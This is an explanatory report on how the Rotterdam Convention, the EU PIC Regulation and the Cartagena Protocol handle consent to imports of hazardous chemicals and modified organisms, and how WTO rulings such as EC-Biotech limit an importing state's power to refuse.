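### Publishing an import response

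Each party has nine months from the dispatch of the guidance document to send its import response. The Rotterdam Convention's *Listing of carbosulfan and fenthion formulations in Annex III* gives the deadline for carbosulfan as 21 July 2026. About a month before that date, 12 parties had replied, according to the joint secretariat of the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions.

A government that refuses imports must treat its own producers and all foreign suppliers alike. One that isn't ready to decide can send an interim response. This may contain a temporary decision, or may only state that the government is considering the matter or needs more information or help.

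The secretariat publishes the responses every June and December, and exporting governments then have up to six months to make their companies comply. If a government's refusal appeared in the June 2026 edition, exporters would have to respect it by December. Until then, the importing state would have to stop any shipments itself.

### When a government does not answer

If a government sends no response on carbosulfan, or says only that it has not yet decided, Article 11 requires exporting parties to block its export to that country, with three exceptions. They may allow exports if the importing country has registered carbosulfan, or if there is evidence that the country has used or imported it before and has not acted to prohibit it. They may also allow exports if the exporter asks for and receives the importing government's explicit consent. That government should answer the request within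 sixty days.

The exception for past use is broad, because most chemicals on the list are old products. If Georgia failed to respond, an exporter could cite farm workers' existing use of carbosulfan there to justify shipping it. Article 11 therefore protects a country much less against chemicals that may already be harming its people than against chemicals that are new to it.

The duty is also temporary. It starts six months after the secretariat first reports that a response is missing, and lasts one year. If the first report on carbosulfan came in December 2026, exporting states would have to hold back shipments from about June 2027 to June 2028. After that, Article 11 would no longer stop them from supplying a country that still had not responded.

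Under Basel, by contrast, an unanswered notice blocks a shipment indefinitely. Rotterdam's time limit is easier to defend for chemicals than it would be for waste, since farmers may depend on a pesticide that their government has not yet reviewed. But an overworked ministry that misses the limit eventually loses the exporters' help in protecting the country, until it sends its answer. The Rotterdam Convention describes a missing response as occurring "in exceptional circumstances", but in June 2026 most parties had at least one overdue.

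### Export notification under Article 12

Most chemicals that some country has banned are not on the Rotterdam list. For these, Article 12 requires the exporting state only to notify the importing state, and only if the exporting state has itself banned or severely restricted the chemical.

If a factory in Belgium makes a pesticide that the EU has banned, the exporting state must notify the importing government before the first export after the ban, and again before the first export in each calendar year. The notice gives the expected date, the importer's name and address, the precautions to take and, if known, the intended use. The exporting state does not have to wait for permission, but it must send a second notice if the importing government doesn't acknowledge the first within 30 days.

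Article 12 gives the importing government information but no veto. The government can still ban a pesticide under its own laws, but Article 12 doesn't require the exporting state to enforce that ban. A country that still allows the pesticide at home doesn't have to give notice when exporting it, however many other countries have banned it.

For a listed chemical, the annual notices stop only after the importing state has sent a response and the secretariat has circulated it. A government that never responds should therefore still receive a notice each year from exporting states that have banned the chemical, even after Article 11 no longer restricts shipments.

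### Chrysotile and the consensus rule

The parties can add a chemical to the list only by consensus, so a single country can keep it off. The original list included crocidolite, or blue asbestos. Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is still not listed, although the parties agreed in 2006 that it met the criteria for listing.

Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, India and Zimbabwe blocked the listing of chrysotile in 2025. The parties had welcomed Belarus as a new member at the start of the same conference. The objectors said there was too little scientific evidence that chrysotile harms health and that it was economically important, according to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the Triple Conference of the Parties* (2025). The EU, which supports listing, replied that these arguments did not fit the treaty's criteria.

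The scientific objection is weak, because the World Health Organization's cancer agency classes all forms of asbestos as carcinogenic to humans. The economic objection is more understandable. Russia and Kazakhstan mine chrysotile on a large scale, and listing would require every party to look at the evidence and publish a decision, and some would probably refuse imports. India could consent and keep buying, so listing need not interrupt its supply. By blocking the listing, the six countries also prevent others from issuing a refusal that Russia would have to enforce.

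Non-producers also object to listings. In 2025, Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Paraguay and Venezuela opposed listing the weedkiller paraquat. Governments that object to listing pesticides mostly worry that their farmers will face higher costs or lose products they rely on.

Listing does not ban a chemical, but Brazil argued that it can still lead private certification schemes to forbid farmers to use a pesticide. It said this happens because guidelines from the FAO and the World Health Organization use the Rotterdam list as one test of whether a pesticide is "highly hazardous". Observers at the conference answered that the main schemes already classed the chemicals proposed for listing as hazardous. The campaign group PAN UK had argued in *Unblocking the Rotterdam Convention* (2023) that there was no evidence that listing had economic or trade effects.

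Brazil's concern has some basis. A separate global framework aims to end the use of highly hazardous pesticides by 2035, so a classification could matter more in future than it has so far. But that seems a better reason to change the guidelines than to deny other importing countries a consent procedure.

The consensus rule can also produce odd results. In 2025 the Stockholm Convention's parties agreed to eliminate the insecticide chlorpyrifos, with exemptions. At the same series of meetings, Russia opposed adding chlorpyrifos to the Rotterdam list, although listing would have required much less than elimination, and Rotterdam's parties put off the decision until 2027.

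### The attempts to change the rule

In 2023 Switzerland, with fourteen co-sponsors, proposed a new list, Annex VIII, for chemicals that the review committee had recommended but the conference could not agree on. The parties would still try for consensus, but if that failed they could add a chemical by a three-quarters majority. Exports of these chemicals would need the importing country's explicit consent. The International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) explained in an open letter supporting the plan that the existing list would keep its consensus rule.

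Opponents said two lists would be confusing and questioned whether the plan was legal. China argued that the plan amounted to changing the existing list, which required consensus. Russia and Saudi Arabia said the sponsors had revised the text so much that they should have submitted it again six months before a conference. Delegates spent two days arguing over who should chair the discussions.

Nigeria called for a vote on the last day. Russia twice challenged the president's ruling that the vote could go ahead, and lost both times in secret ballots. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that 92 of the 132 parties voting in the final ballot supported the amendment, short of the 99 it needed.

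Even if the amendment had passed, it would not have taken effect until three-quarters of all the parties, about 124 countries, had ratified it, and it would have bound only those that did. Russia could have stayed out and kept exporting chrysotile without asking importing countries for consent. The new list would probably have helped more with pesticides, at least those made in countries willing to ratify.

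Some governments have also wanted the conference's rules of procedure to allow majority voting on substantive matters. The EU supported this in 2023, while China, Saudi Arabia, Argentina and Brazil preferred consensus. The parties deferred the question to 2025 and then to 2027. Changing those rules would not let the parties list chemicals by majority vote, because the treaty itself requires consensus for listings.

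According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the 2025 conference considered narrower proposals. Brazil wanted a permanent committee on the treaty's effectiveness, and an end to the FAO and the World Health Organization using the list to classify pesticides. The EU opposed another committee and suggested studying how certifiers use the list. Kazakhstan proposed dropping any item that the conference had failed to settle after three ordinary meetings, which could have removed chrysotile from the agenda permanently. Kazakhstan withdrew the proposal after a debate.

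The parties settled on training review committee members and exchanging more information. They also invited the joint FAO and World Health Organization expert meeting on pesticides to discuss the guidelines. None of this changes how the parties list a chemical. Objections to listing carbosulfan disappeared without a change in the rules, but the parties have now waited twenty years for that to happen with chrysotile.

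### Explicit consent in the EU

The EU's Regulation 649/2012, usually called the PIC Regulation, requires the importing country's consent for many chemicals that are not on the Rotterdam Convention's list. It applies to exports to every country, including those outside the treaty, such as the United States. The European Commission's *Summary of the Synthesis Report* (2025) describes how the regulation works.

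The regulation sorts chemicals into three groups:

| Part of the EU's Annex I | What it covers | What an export requires |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | Chemicals banned or severely restricted under EU law | Notification |
| Part 2 | Those whose bans also qualify for notification to the Rotterdam secretariat | Notification and explicit consent |
| Part 3 | Chemicals on the Rotterdam list | Notification and explicit consent, unless a party has already published its agreement to import |

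Suppose a Spanish company wants to sell a banned weedkiller listed in Part 2 to a buyer in Peru. It sends an export notification to the Spanish authority, which checks it and passes it to the European Chemicals Agency, which forwards it to Peru. The company could then ship under Article 12 of the treaty, but the EU regulation also requires it to wait for Peru to agree, even if Peru has no law against the weedkiller.

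If the importing country has not replied to a consent request within 60 days, the exporter can ask for a waiver. The exporting country's authority decides each case in consultation with the Commission and can grant the waiver only under certain conditions. It can also waive consent for a Part 2 chemical going to an OECD country. Waivers for unanswered requests matter because more than 40 per cent of consent requests in 2020–2022 received no response. The EU's rule is still stricter than Article 12, since a country that replies can refuse, but it gives less protection to a country whose officials cannot keep up with the requests.

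### Exporting pesticides that Europe bans

Critics object that European companies can still export pesticides that European farmers are not allowed to use. The EU added 48 substances to its export list between 2020 and 2022, 35 of them because it had banned them as pesticides. A company exporting a listed substance must notify the importing country or obtain its consent, but it can often still export the product. Mehri described much the same complaint about American companies in the 1980s.

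The usual reply is that importing countries can choose for themselves. A European ban reflects European crops, pests and alternatives, and a government facing a locust swarm may reasonably accept a risk that Belgium would not. PAN UK also says the Rotterdam Convention leaves each party to decide which controls suit its national conditions.

The carbosulfan case partly supports both sides. The EU's decision rested partly on missing data, and another government might obtain that data and reach a different conclusion. But a carcinogenic impurity is as hazardous in other countries as in the EU, and workers with less protective clothing are likely to absorb more of it. Senegal and seven other African states also took their own action against carbosulfan.

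An importing government has much less control if it has not made a choice. Under EU rules, exporting a chemical listed in Part 1 requires only a notice, and a waiver can let an export go ahead if the government doesn't respond. The EU also bans exports of persistent organic pollutants and some products containing mercury, even to countries that would accept them.

Extending that prohibition to all banned pesticides would end the double standard, but buyers might turn to factories in countries that do not ask for consent. The EU could instead stop granting waivers for pesticides when a government does not reply. European companies would then have to wait for a decision, but some farmers would lose products their governments had no objection to.

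## The Cartagena Protocol: agreement before the first import of a modified organism

Under the Cartagena Protocol, modified seed for planting normally can't be exported until the importing state agrees in writing. This is stricter than the European rule for banned pesticides, which lets officials allow an export if the importing government doesn't answer a request about it. But the protocol requires this advance informed agreement (AIA) only before the first import, and doesn't require it for grain meant for eating or processing, which makes up most of the international trade in modified crops.

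### A maize seed through Articles 7 to 10

Suppose a South African company wants to sell maize seed to Kenyan farmers, who would plant it outdoors. The maize contains an inserted bacterial gene that makes it poisonous to some caterpillars. Both countries are parties to the protocol, which requires South Africa to notify Kenya's competent authority in writing or make the company do so (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2000). The notice must describe the maize, the inserted gene and the intended use, and include any existing risk assessment. South African law must require this information to be accurate.

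Kenya has 90 days from receiving the notice to acknowledge it. In the acknowledgement, officials give the date of receipt and say whether the file looks complete. They also say whether they will decide under the protocol's procedure or under Kenya's own law, which must be consistent with the protocol.

Within the same 90 days, Kenya must tell the company whether it has to wait for written consent or may ship without it after at least 90 days. The second option is a form of tacit consent, but it applies only if the importing state has chosen it in writing.

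Kenya must then ensure that somebody assesses the risks. For this maize, the assessors would ask whether the toxin might kill harmless insects and whether pollen could carry the gene into local varieties. They would judge how likely and serious each effect would be, and whether farmers could manage it. Kenya can require the company to carry out and pay for the assessment, whereas the Basel parties are still discussing how to recover such costs. But the company has an interest in finding its seed safe, so Kenya still needs officials who can spot a weak assessment.

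Kenya must decide within 270 days of receiving the notice, including the 90 days for acknowledgement. It can approve the import, with or without conditions, or prohibit it. It can also extend the deadline by a defined period or ask for more information, in which case the days spent waiting for the answer don't count toward the 270. It must give reasons unless it approves without conditions.

The process can therefore take much longer than nine months. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Review of consistency of information between the fourth national reports* (2024), Costa Rica used most of these options on six applications to import modified cotton. It approved two with conditions, asked for more information about three and extended the deadline for the other.

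If Kenya never acknowledges the notice or never decides, its silence does not count as consent. This protection has no time limit, unlike the one under Rotterdam. When a developing country misses a deadline, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Procedures and mechanisms for facilitating decision-making by Parties of import* allows the exporting state to ask why, send a reminder and help pay for expert advice. An importing state might reasonably be wary of advice funded by the seller's government, but it can also ask the secretariat for help from a roster of experts as soon as it receives a notice.

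### Why only the first import needs agreement

Each shipment of hazardous waste adds to the amount the importing state has to deal with, so it makes sense for Basel to require consent each time. With modified seed, the main question is how the plant will behave in the local environment, and the answer is largely the same for the tenth shipment as for the first. Seed also reproduces. Once farmers have planted it and saved some of the harvest, refusing the next shipment may do little to remove the gene from the country's fields, so the importing state has the most control before the first seed arrives.

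Some risks grow with scale, however. Caterpillars are more likely to evolve resistance to the toxin if farmers across a whole region grow the maize than if only a few do. Kenya can allow for this when it approves the first import, because its decision should cover how the approval applies to later imports of the same organism. Kenya may also require a new risk assessment for those imports.

Article 12 lets an importing state review and change its decision at any time in light of new scientific information about possible harm. If ecologists found after three seasons that the maize was killing a useful insect, Kenya could withdraw its approval. It would then have 30 days to explain its reasons to earlier applicants and on the Biosafety Clearing-House, the protocol's online database. A fall in maize prices would not justify a change under Article 12, whereas a party to the Rotterdam Convention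 can change its import response whenever it likes.

The company or the South African government can also ask Kenya to review its decision if a change in circumstances might affect the risk assessment, or if new scientific or technical information is available. Kenya must reply with reasons within 90 days but does not have to change its decision. Withdrawing an approval stops later imports but does not remove seed that farmers have already planted.

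Governments can waive the procedure for imports they consider safe, or let a shipment leave at the same time as its notice.

### The same maize shipped as grain

Now suppose South African farmers grow the maize and a trader wants to ship the harvest to Kenya for flour and animal feed. The kernels can still grow, but because the trader doesn't intend anyone to plant them, Article 11 applies instead of AIA.

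When South Africa approves the maize for use at home, it must tell the other parties through the database within 15 days. It must write to Kenya separately only if Kenya has told the secretariat that it cannot use the database. Article 11 does not require South Africa to hold the grain until Kenya agrees.

Kenya can still refuse the grain under its own law if that law is consistent with the protocol's objective. A developing country without such a law can declare through the database that it will decide before the first import, after a risk assessment and within 270 days. Failure to decide counts as neither consent nor refusal, unless the country has specified otherwise.

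The importing state therefore keeps the legal power to refuse, but it has to find out about the maize, have a law or a declaration in place, and enforce its decision at its own ports. Finding out can be difficult. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity, 33 parties reported approving modified crops for food, feed or processing, but 19 of them had published none of those approvals in the database as Article 11 decisions. The 19 included Paraguay, a large soybean exporter.

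### Transit, laboratories and medicines

If lorries carry modified seed for planting through Tanzania to Kenya, the advance informed agreement (AIA) procedure gives Tanzania no notice and no right to refuse. Tanzania can still regulate the transit under its own law. UNEP's *Decisions and Declarations*, a guide for officials, tells governments that regulate transit to record this in the protocol's database. The Basel Convention protects transit states better, even though maize spilled from a torn sack could grow beside the road.

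A shipment to a sealed laboratory in Nairobi does not need AIA either. The protocol calls this contained use, meaning work inside a facility under measures that effectively limit the organism's contact with the outside environment. The exemption applies only if the laboratory meets the importing state's standards, so Kenya keeps control by setting those standards, and it may also require a risk assessment before deciding on the import. A fenced field would probably not qualify, because pollen can blow over a fence. The parties have confirmed that a field trial counts as release into the environment unless it meets the definition of contained use.

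Finally, suppose that instead of maize the company is sending a live modified virus for use as a human vaccine. Article 5 exempts the shipment from the whole protocol if another international agreement or organisation deals with the product. Kenya may still require a risk assessment before it decides on the import, and its medicines regulator can refuse the vaccine under national law. The exemption does not cover animal medicines, so a live modified vaccine for chickens could still need AIA.

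### The bargain of January 2000

The main exporters made the grain exemption a condition of their agreement. Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay negotiated together as the Miami Group. The United States could not join the protocol, but it strongly influenced the talks through this group. Most developing countries wanted AIA to cover grain as well as seed. Negotiations in Cartagena, Colombia, broke down in February 1999, largely over this question and the protocol's relationship to trade rules. Governments reached a deal in Montreal on 29 January 2000.

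The exporters' argument was mostly practical. Grain from many farms is mixed in silos and ships, so a single cargo may contain several modified varieties as well as ordinary maize. Keeping modified and ordinary crops apart costs money, and Indonesia has reported that its suppliers mix them to keep prices down. If each variety needed separate approval in each importing country, a few unapproved kernels could hold up the whole ship. The exporters also argued that grain for eating or processing would not enter the environment.

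Importing governments could hardly apply their own laws to grain they could not identify, so in return for the exemption they obtained a labelling rule. A cargo's papers must state that it "may contain" modified organisms that are not for release into the environment, and must give a contact for further information. This was a fairly small concession, because a trader can use those words without testing or separating the grain. The papers for planting seed, by contrast, must name the organism and describe its relevant traits.

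The importers also obtained explicit wording on precaution. On trade law, the preamble states that the protocol does not change the parties' rights and duties under existing agreements, and that this does not make the protocol subordinate to those agreements. Each side could cite the preamble to support its position, but the wording left unclear what would happen if a refusal conflicted with trade rules.

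The negotiators postponed the detailed labelling requirements. In 2006 the parties agreed that a cargo's papers should use the word "contains" if the exporter knows which modified organisms are present, for instance because it has kept the varieties separate. For an ordinary mixed cargo, "may contain" is still enough.

### When somebody plants the grain

A farmer who is short of seed may plant maize that a shop sold as food. This seems to have happened in Mexico, where maize was first domesticated. In 1998 the Mexican government stopped allowing farmers to plant modified maize, to protect native varieties, but it still allowed imports of American grain.

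In 2001 the biologists David Quist and Ignacio Chapela reported finding modified DNA in native maize in Oaxaca, Mexico. Other scientists disputed part of their analysis, and a later survey there found no modified genes. But in 2004 the environmental commission of the North American free trade area concluded that modified genes had entered Mexican maize, probably because farmers had planted imported grain. It recommended milling imported grain as soon as it crossed the border.

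The protocol was not yet in force in 2001, but it probably would not have prevented this even if it had been. The maize crossed the border as food, and when farmers planted it inside Mexico, there was no second crossing to which AIA could apply. Like Basel's definition of waste, the exemption is weak because it depends on what somebody intends to do with the goods. Even when a grain exporter is honest about its intention, officials may learn very little from it about what a farmer will do.

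Milling is a more reliable safeguard than a label, because flour cannot grow. In years of shortage, Zimbabwe imports grain from countries that grow modified crops, and government inspectors supervise the milling to keep the grain out of the environment. But the government needs enough mills and inspectors, and maize flour spoils sooner than whole grain.

The case for the exemption is much stronger for soybeans crushed at a factory beside the port than for whole maize sold in farming villages. A narrower exemption could have covered only grain that the importer would mill or crush on arrival. Much of the bulk trade would still have been exempt from advance informed agreement (AIA), but the procedure would have applied to the shipments most likely to end up in a field.

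### Exporters outside the protocol

Unlike Basel, the Cartagena Protocol does not ban trade with non-parties. Article 24 requires only that such trade be consistent with the protocol's objective, which is too broad to give much guidance. A ban would have forced importing countries to choose between the protocol and some of their main suppliers of maize and soybeans, and many would probably not have joined. Uruguay has since become a party, but the Miami Group's largest exporters still have not.

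If the company selling seed to Kenya were American, the United States would have no duty under the protocol to notify Kenya or to stop the seed from leaving without consent. Kenya would have to enforce its own law. Article 25 lets a party ask the party from which an illegal shipment came to pay to have the organisms returned or destroyed, but Kenya could not use it against the United States, which is not a party. Even between parties this is only a request, whereas the Basel Convention can require the exporting state to take illegal waste back.

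Seed companies from countries outside the protocol still have good reasons to seek approval, since they need to sell openly to farmers and may want to operate in the importing country for years. The exporting country's absence from the protocol matters more for grain. Indonesia reported importing maize and soybeans from countries such as the United States and Argentina with no label identifying them as modified. The importers do not apply for safety assessments because they consider the crops unmodified, although almost all the soybeans grown in those two countries are modified. The "may contain" rule does not bind either exporting government, so Indonesia would have to require labels itself or test the cargoes.

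### National laws and the 2026 meeting

Countries therefore rely heavily on their own approval laws, which can apply to seed from any country and can also cover grain, transit and laboratories. Vietnam has assessed and certified five types of modified maize for release under its own procedures. In 2016 Kenya approved performance trials of a caterpillar-resistant maize much like the seed in the example.

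The protocol gives countries a reason to write such laws and a minimum standard to follow, but many still lack the staff to apply them. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2023) contains a plan to 2030, which the parties adopted more than 19 years after the protocol took effect. The plan's first goal is for every party to have a working biosafety system, including trained officials. At the same meeting, the parties reminded one another to designate competent authorities, because exporters have nobody to notify without them.

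Seed also crosses borders without an application. One government told the secretariat about an illegal release of modified maize near a border where people trade informally. Fifteen parties said they had learned of modified organisms entering their territory unintentionally, but in 2024 the database had no notices of releases that might have caused such movements.

The parties held their twelfth meeting in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026, after disagreeing about whether to produce more guidance on risk assessment. In early 2025, the secretariat had asked governments which topics they needed help with, according to the Biosafety Clearing-House. An earlier decision, published by the Convention on Biological Diversity, had also called for an expert meeting and for training, particularly on gene drives, which spread a trait through a wild population. In *Discussions on risk assessment of living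 modified organisms stuck in a loop*, Lim (2025) reported for the campaign group Third World Network that a small minority of parties blocked further guidance at preparatory talks in October 2025. Other preparatory talks in August 2026 produced a recommendation on reviewing how countries implement the protocol, according to IISD.

On 23 October the parties adopted eight decisions, according to EconoTimes' *COP17 Plenary Adopts 14 Decisions as Cali Fund Talks Continue* (2026). Tribune Online's *UN Biodiversity Summit enters decisive final week as govts confront finance gaps* reported that the decisions covered monitoring and reporting, compliance and stronger national processes, among other subjects. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), issued on the closing day, also lists a decision on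 risk assessment. None of these accounts mentions any change to the AIA deadlines or the grain exemption.

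## The EC–Biotech dispute and the limits trade law sets on refusal

The Cartagena Protocol does not make clear what happens when a refusal to import modified crops conflicts with trade rules. Most of the protocol's parties also belong to the WTO, where a government can challenge another's import restrictions before a panel of trade experts. A government that loses must change its restriction or risk retaliation, usually extra tariffs on its exports. Kenya can therefore refuse modified maize under the protocol and still face retaliation if it could not defend the refusal at the WTO.

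In 2006 a WTO panel ruled against European restrictions on modified crops in the dispute known as EC–Biotech. Of all WTO cases, this one came closest to testing a refusal of the kind the protocol allows, although the panel decided it did not have to take the protocol into account.

### Risk assessment under the SPS Agreement

The panel applied the WTO's Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement), which took effect in 1995. It covers measures that protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases, and toxins or contaminants in food. Under Article 5, governments must base such measures on "an assessment, as appropriate to the circumstances, of the risks".

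Suppose Kenya refuses the caterpillar-resistant maize from South Africa, and South Africa complains to the WTO. Under Article 5.1, Kenya would need an assessment of this maize and of the particular harm it fears, such as the inserted gene spreading into local varieties. A general study of modified crops would not be specific enough.

Kenya could rely on an assessment by another government or an international body, and the assessment wouldn't have to reflect majority scientific opinion. In a 1998 dispute over hormone-treated beef, the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, accepted that a government may act on a minority view from respected scientists. Kenya could also decide how much risk to tolerate, even none. But its refusal would have to follow reasonably from the assessment and could not restrict trade more than necessary. If a strip of unplanted land around each field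 would protect local maize as well as a complete ban, and Kenya could realistically enforce that requirement, the ban would be hard to defend.

Article 5.7 lets a government adopt a provisional measure, based on the information available, when there is too little scientific evidence for an adequate risk assessment. The government must then seek more information and review the measure within a reasonable time. Disagreement among scientists does not by itself make the evidence insufficient.

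If nobody had studied how the toxin affects East African insects, Kenya could probably refuse the maize provisionally while it arranged a trial. If it did no further work for ten years, it might lose the protection of Article 5.7, even though the risk would be just as uncertain. Lang (2008) warned that WTO panels' treatment of these follow-up duties could make it difficult for governments to design food safety rules. The duties would be especially hard on a government that had stopped its research for lack of money.

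### Europe's halt to approvals

From 1990, companies needed approval under EU law before selling a genetically modified crop. They applied to one national authority, and if other governments objected, the application went to EU scientific committees and then to a vote among the member states.

The EU approved nine genetically modified crop varieties between 1994 and 1998, then stopped in October 1998, according to *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules Based System* by Global Farmer Network, which supports the technology. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would try to prevent further approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing modified products. Applications stopped reaching a final decision, although the EU never passed a law suspending approvals.

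Some governments also banned crops that the EU had already approved. Austria was the first, with a maize variety in February 1997.

In May 2003, the United States, Canada and Argentina brought a WTO dispute against the EU, then known there as the European Communities. All three had belonged to the Miami Group, which kept grain out of the protocol's consent procedure. The United States had the most at stake, with 55 per cent of the world's area planted with genetically modified crops in 2005, according to an industry-supported estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service (2006).

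The complainants also worried about other importers. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, records that the United States blamed the halt for encouraging some developing countries to restrict modified crops and hold up research. The EU replied that it was defending every government's right to approve such products only after a careful assessment.

The complaint covered three kinds of measure: the general halt, the handling of individual applications, and the national bans (Howse and Horn, *European Communities*, 2009). The panel started work in March 2004 and repeatedly postponed its report (Wüger, *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*, 2006). When the report came out in September 2006, it was by far the longest in the WTO's history (Bodansky and Lester, *European Communities—Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, 2007). Neither side appealed.

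### Undue delay

The panel found that the EU had applied a general halt on approvals from June 1999 to 29 August 2003, the day the WTO established the panel. The EU had denied that the halt existed. It did not approve another modified crop until May 2004.

The complainants argued that the halt was a health measure adopted without the risk assessment that Article 5.1 of the SPS Agreement requires. The panel disagreed, finding that Article 5.1 did not apply because the EU had postponed its decisions on the crops rather than rejected them. But the agreement also requires governments to complete approval procedures "without undue delay", and the panel found that the EU had broken this rule. It reached the same conclusion on 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined.

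The EU had argued that the science was still developing and that it was sensible to wait for the new labelling rules. The panel accepted that a government may need time to be careful, but not that uncertainty entitled the EU to postpone a decision for years. If the EU was unsure about a crop, it could have refused it, approved it with conditions or taken a provisional measure under Article 5.7.

This poses a problem for Basel and Cartagena, which let an importing state keep out waste or seed by not answering. Under trade law, not answering may be harder to defend than refusing outright. If Kenya left the South African application unanswered for five years, South Africa could complain to the WTO about undue delay.

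Kenya might reply that it had too few experts. The panel considered the reasons for each delay as well as its length, so a future panel might excuse a real shortage of staff more readily than political deadlock among wealthy governments. That argument seems untested. A government short of experts would be safer giving a reasoned provisional refusal than no answer.

### Why the national bans failed

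The panel also examined nine bans imposed by Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg. EU law allowed a government to restrict an approved product temporarily if it had good reason to think the product was dangerous. Unlike the general halt, the bans were health measures, so Articles 5.1 and 5.7 applied to them.

The EU's scientific committees had assessed the crops before their approval. They later reviewed the arguments for the bans and found no reason to change their conclusions. The national governments submitted studies, but the panel found that these were not risk assessments under the SPS Agreement. A study that only identifies a possible harm, or calls for more research, does not evaluate how likely the harm is. According to the WTO's summary, reproduced in the University of Reading's *WTO News Item, 29 September 2006* (2006), the panel therefore presumed that the bans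 lacked sufficient scientific evidence.

The governments couldn't justify precaution under Article 5.7 either. The EU's own committees had been able to assess the risks, so the panel concluded that there was enough evidence for a risk assessment.

Many importing countries would have a better claim to Article 5.7, because nobody has assessed the crop in their conditions. South Africa could offer Kenya its regulators' file on the maize, but the file might not cover Kenyan insects or wild plants. In 2008, when the beef dispute returned, the Appellate Body made Article 5.7 a little easier to use. It accepted that new studies can make the evidence insufficient again by casting doubt on an earlier assessment, even if they don't overturn it.

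### Safety and precaution

The panel did not decide whether modified crops are safe or whether they count as "like" ordinary crops. Likeness matters because WTO rules generally forbid governments to treat like products differently based on their origin. The panel also did not rule on whether the EU could require approval before sale, because the complainants had not challenged the approval law itself.

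Both sides have sometimes overstated the ruling. It did not establish that the crops were safe, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the United States had itself maintained that their safety was not at issue. The ruling also left governments the right to refuse them. The Oakland Institute, an advocacy group, pointed out that EU law still allowed bans on particular products if governments supported them with a proper risk assessment.

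The panel also avoided ruling on the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that a government may act against a serious threat before the science is certain. The EU called it a general principle of international law, while the United States called it only an "approach" with no agreed content. According to the panel's report, the WTO's *European Communities* (2006), no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle, and the panel could decide the case without settling its status.

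The Appellate Body had taken a similar position in 1998. It accepted that Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement reflects the precautionary principle, but held that the principle cannot excuse a measure that otherwise breaks the agreement.

### Why the panel did not use the Cartagena Protocol

The EU asked the panel to interpret the SPS Agreement in light of the protocol and its parent treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity. It relied on Article 31(3)(c) of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the standard rules for interpreting treaties. That article requires interpreters to take into account "any relevant rules of international law applicable in the relations between the parties".

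The disagreement was about who "the parties" are. The panel decided that they are all the parties to the treaty being interpreted, which here meant every WTO member. The Vienna Convention defines a party as a state bound by the treaty, and it uses "the parties to a dispute" elsewhere, so the drafters could have used that phrase here if they had meant it. The panel also noted that Article 31(3)(c) is compulsory, so on the EU's reading, treaties that a state had decided not to accept could change the meaning of its WTO obligations. The panel saw no reason why any state would have agreed to that.

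The panel then checked which countries had joined the two treaties. The United States had not ratified the Convention on Biological Diversity, and none of the three complainants was a party to the protocol. The protocol had taken effect on 11 September 2003, two weeks after the WTO established the panel.

The panel accepted that it could still consult environmental treaties as evidence of a word's ordinary meaning, as it might a dictionary. But it found that the EU had not explained how the provisions it cited were relevant, and decided not to rely on them.

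The panel's definition of "the parties" excludes almost every environmental treaty. Basel fails the test because the United States has not joined it. It would still fail if the United States joined, because Taiwan, a WTO member under the name Chinese Taipei, cannot join United Nations treaties. On this reading, a panel would have no duty to consider Basel even in a dispute between two countries that had ratified it.

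The main criticism of the ruling is that it would cut WTO rules off from the rest of international law. In 2006 an International Law Commission study group, led by the Finnish lawyer Martti Koskenniemi, pointed out that large treaties hardly ever have exactly the same members, so WTO rules would become more isolated as more countries joined. The study group preferred to consider another treaty whenever all the states in the dispute had joined it. An analysis reposted by Our World Is Not for Sale, a network critical of the WTO, predicted that future panels would be unlikely to use environmental treaties when interpreting trade rules.

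The panel's defenders can answer that WTO rules should mean the same thing for every member. If the protocol relaxed the SPS Agreement between Kenya and South Africa but not between Kenya and the United States, Kenya could lawfully refuse South African maize but would have to accept identical American maize. The panel's point about sovereignty is also a good one, because the United States had declined to join the protocol and it would be odd for a treaty based on consent to bind it anyway.

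But the argument from sovereignty supports only a narrower ruling. The panel could have protected the United States by holding that a treaty doesn't count against a disputing state that hasn't joined it, without also excluding treaties that all the disputing states have accepted. It expressly left open whether it could have used such a treaty if they had all asked it to. A trade-law blog post, *WTO and MEAs* (2007), suggests that the panel was probably very happy to avoid the harder case.

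The Appellate Body returned to the question in 2011, in a dispute over subsidies to Airbus. It called for a balance between respecting a member's other international obligations and reading WTO law consistently for all members, but it did not decide what "the parties" means. South Africa and Kenya are both bound by the protocol, but if South Africa brought a WTO case against Kenya, neither could be sure whether the panel would consider the protocol.

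Governments can avoid this uncertainty when they write a trade agreement. The North American Free Trade Agreement of 1994 gave Basel's specific trade obligations priority in a conflict, but only once all three members had joined Basel, which the United States never did.

### Brazil's ban on retreaded tyres

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main agreement on goods, would usually apply when a country refuses to import waste. It generally prohibits import bans, but Article XX allows measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". A government may not use this exception to discriminate unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail.

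Brazil had banned imports of retreaded tyres, which are used tyres with a new outer layer. They wear out sooner than new ones and usually can't be retreaded again, so importing them would have left Brazil with more waste. Mosquitoes that carry dengue can breed in the rainwater that abandoned tyres collect, and burning tyres give off toxic smoke. The EU, whose companies exported retreaded tyres, challenged the ban in 2005.

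In December 2007 the Appellate Body accepted that Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres could be necessary to protect health. Brazil did not have to calculate how many cases of dengue the ban would prevent, because it could show in other ways that fewer imports would mean less waste. The EU suggested alternatives such as landfill and controlled burning, but these were expensive or had risks of their own.

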